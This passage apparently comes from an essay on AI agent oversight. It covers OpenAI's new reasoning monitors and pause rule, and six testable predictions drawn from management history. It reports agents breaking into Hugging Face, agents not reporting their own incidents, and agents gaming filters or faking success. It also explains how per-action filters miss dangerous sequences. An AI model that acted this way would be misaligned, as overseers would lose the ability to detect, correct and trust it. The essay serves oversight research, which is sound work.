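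OpenAI has also changed what happens when staff are unsure. It aims for its new monitors, which read agents' reasoning and actions, to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff had needed a reason to stop the test. Toyota's cord works the same way as the new rule, since the line stops unless someone clears the problem in time. OpenAI says that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitors knowing what the agents had done, so this is weak evidence of how they will perform on a different problem.

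These advantages are greatest when a single action is recognizably dangerous, and much smaller when the danger lies in a sequence of actions. The agents at OpenAI built their first message board with credentials the company had given them, without exploiting any flaw. A filter that judged each note separately might have found nothing to block. Anthropic has reported attacks through customers' compromised accounts, several of which it caught only by looking across many requests over time. A filter for dangerous actions also does not detect finished work that is safe but wrong.

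### Six predictions

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for tracking, among other things, whether people can still oversee AI research as machines take over more of it. With measures like these, researchers could test whether the history of management by exception applies to AI agents. Each prediction below rests on an earlier finding, and an observation could prove it wrong.

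1. Most serious incidents will come to light through a victim, an outside researcher, an automated alarm or visible damage, and few through an agent's own report. Subordinates from Vietnam to Barings seldom reported what counted against them, and agents have so far stayed silent without the same motives. The prediction fails if, over the next two years, agents are the first to report most of the serious incidents and near misses that companies record. Near misses have to count, because a problem that an agent reports early may never become serious.

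2. When a company monitors more of its agents' work, its count of minor incidents will rise without a matching rise in serious harm. Edmondson found more recorded errors in the better hospital units. A company that moved from reading a small sample to reading everything, and found no more minor incidents per million actions than it had recorded before, would contradict this.

3. If developers reward agents for getting actions past a filter, too many actions will score just below the level at which the filter blocks them. English ambulance services produced a spike like this at eight minutes. To test it, a developer could compare the scores before and after training. A distribution that remained smooth around the threshold would refute the prediction.

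4. Agents will break rules less often if they can report a task as impossible and earn more for doing so than for a dishonest success. This follows from Deming's objection to goals beyond a system's capacity and from Toyota's stop cord. A developer could assign the same difficult tasks at random to agents trained with and without such an exit. Equal rates of rule-breaking would count against the prediction, and so would a flood of agents that gave up on tasks they could have solved.

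5. A second check by a copy of the same model will add much less protection than an equally accurate check of a different kind. A second pilot caught relatively few additional errors when both pilots understood the situation in the same way. The prediction is wrong if two copies overlap in the dangerous actions they miss no more than two models from different developers do.

6. Engineers who do part of the work by hand every week will find more planted faults in agents' work than engineers who only supervise. Parasuraman and his colleagues found that ten minutes of manual control made people better at detecting a machine's failures, and Bainbridge expected skills to fade without practice. If a company assigned engineers to the two arrangements at random and both groups found the same share of faults after a year, the argument about lost skill would not hold for this kind of work.
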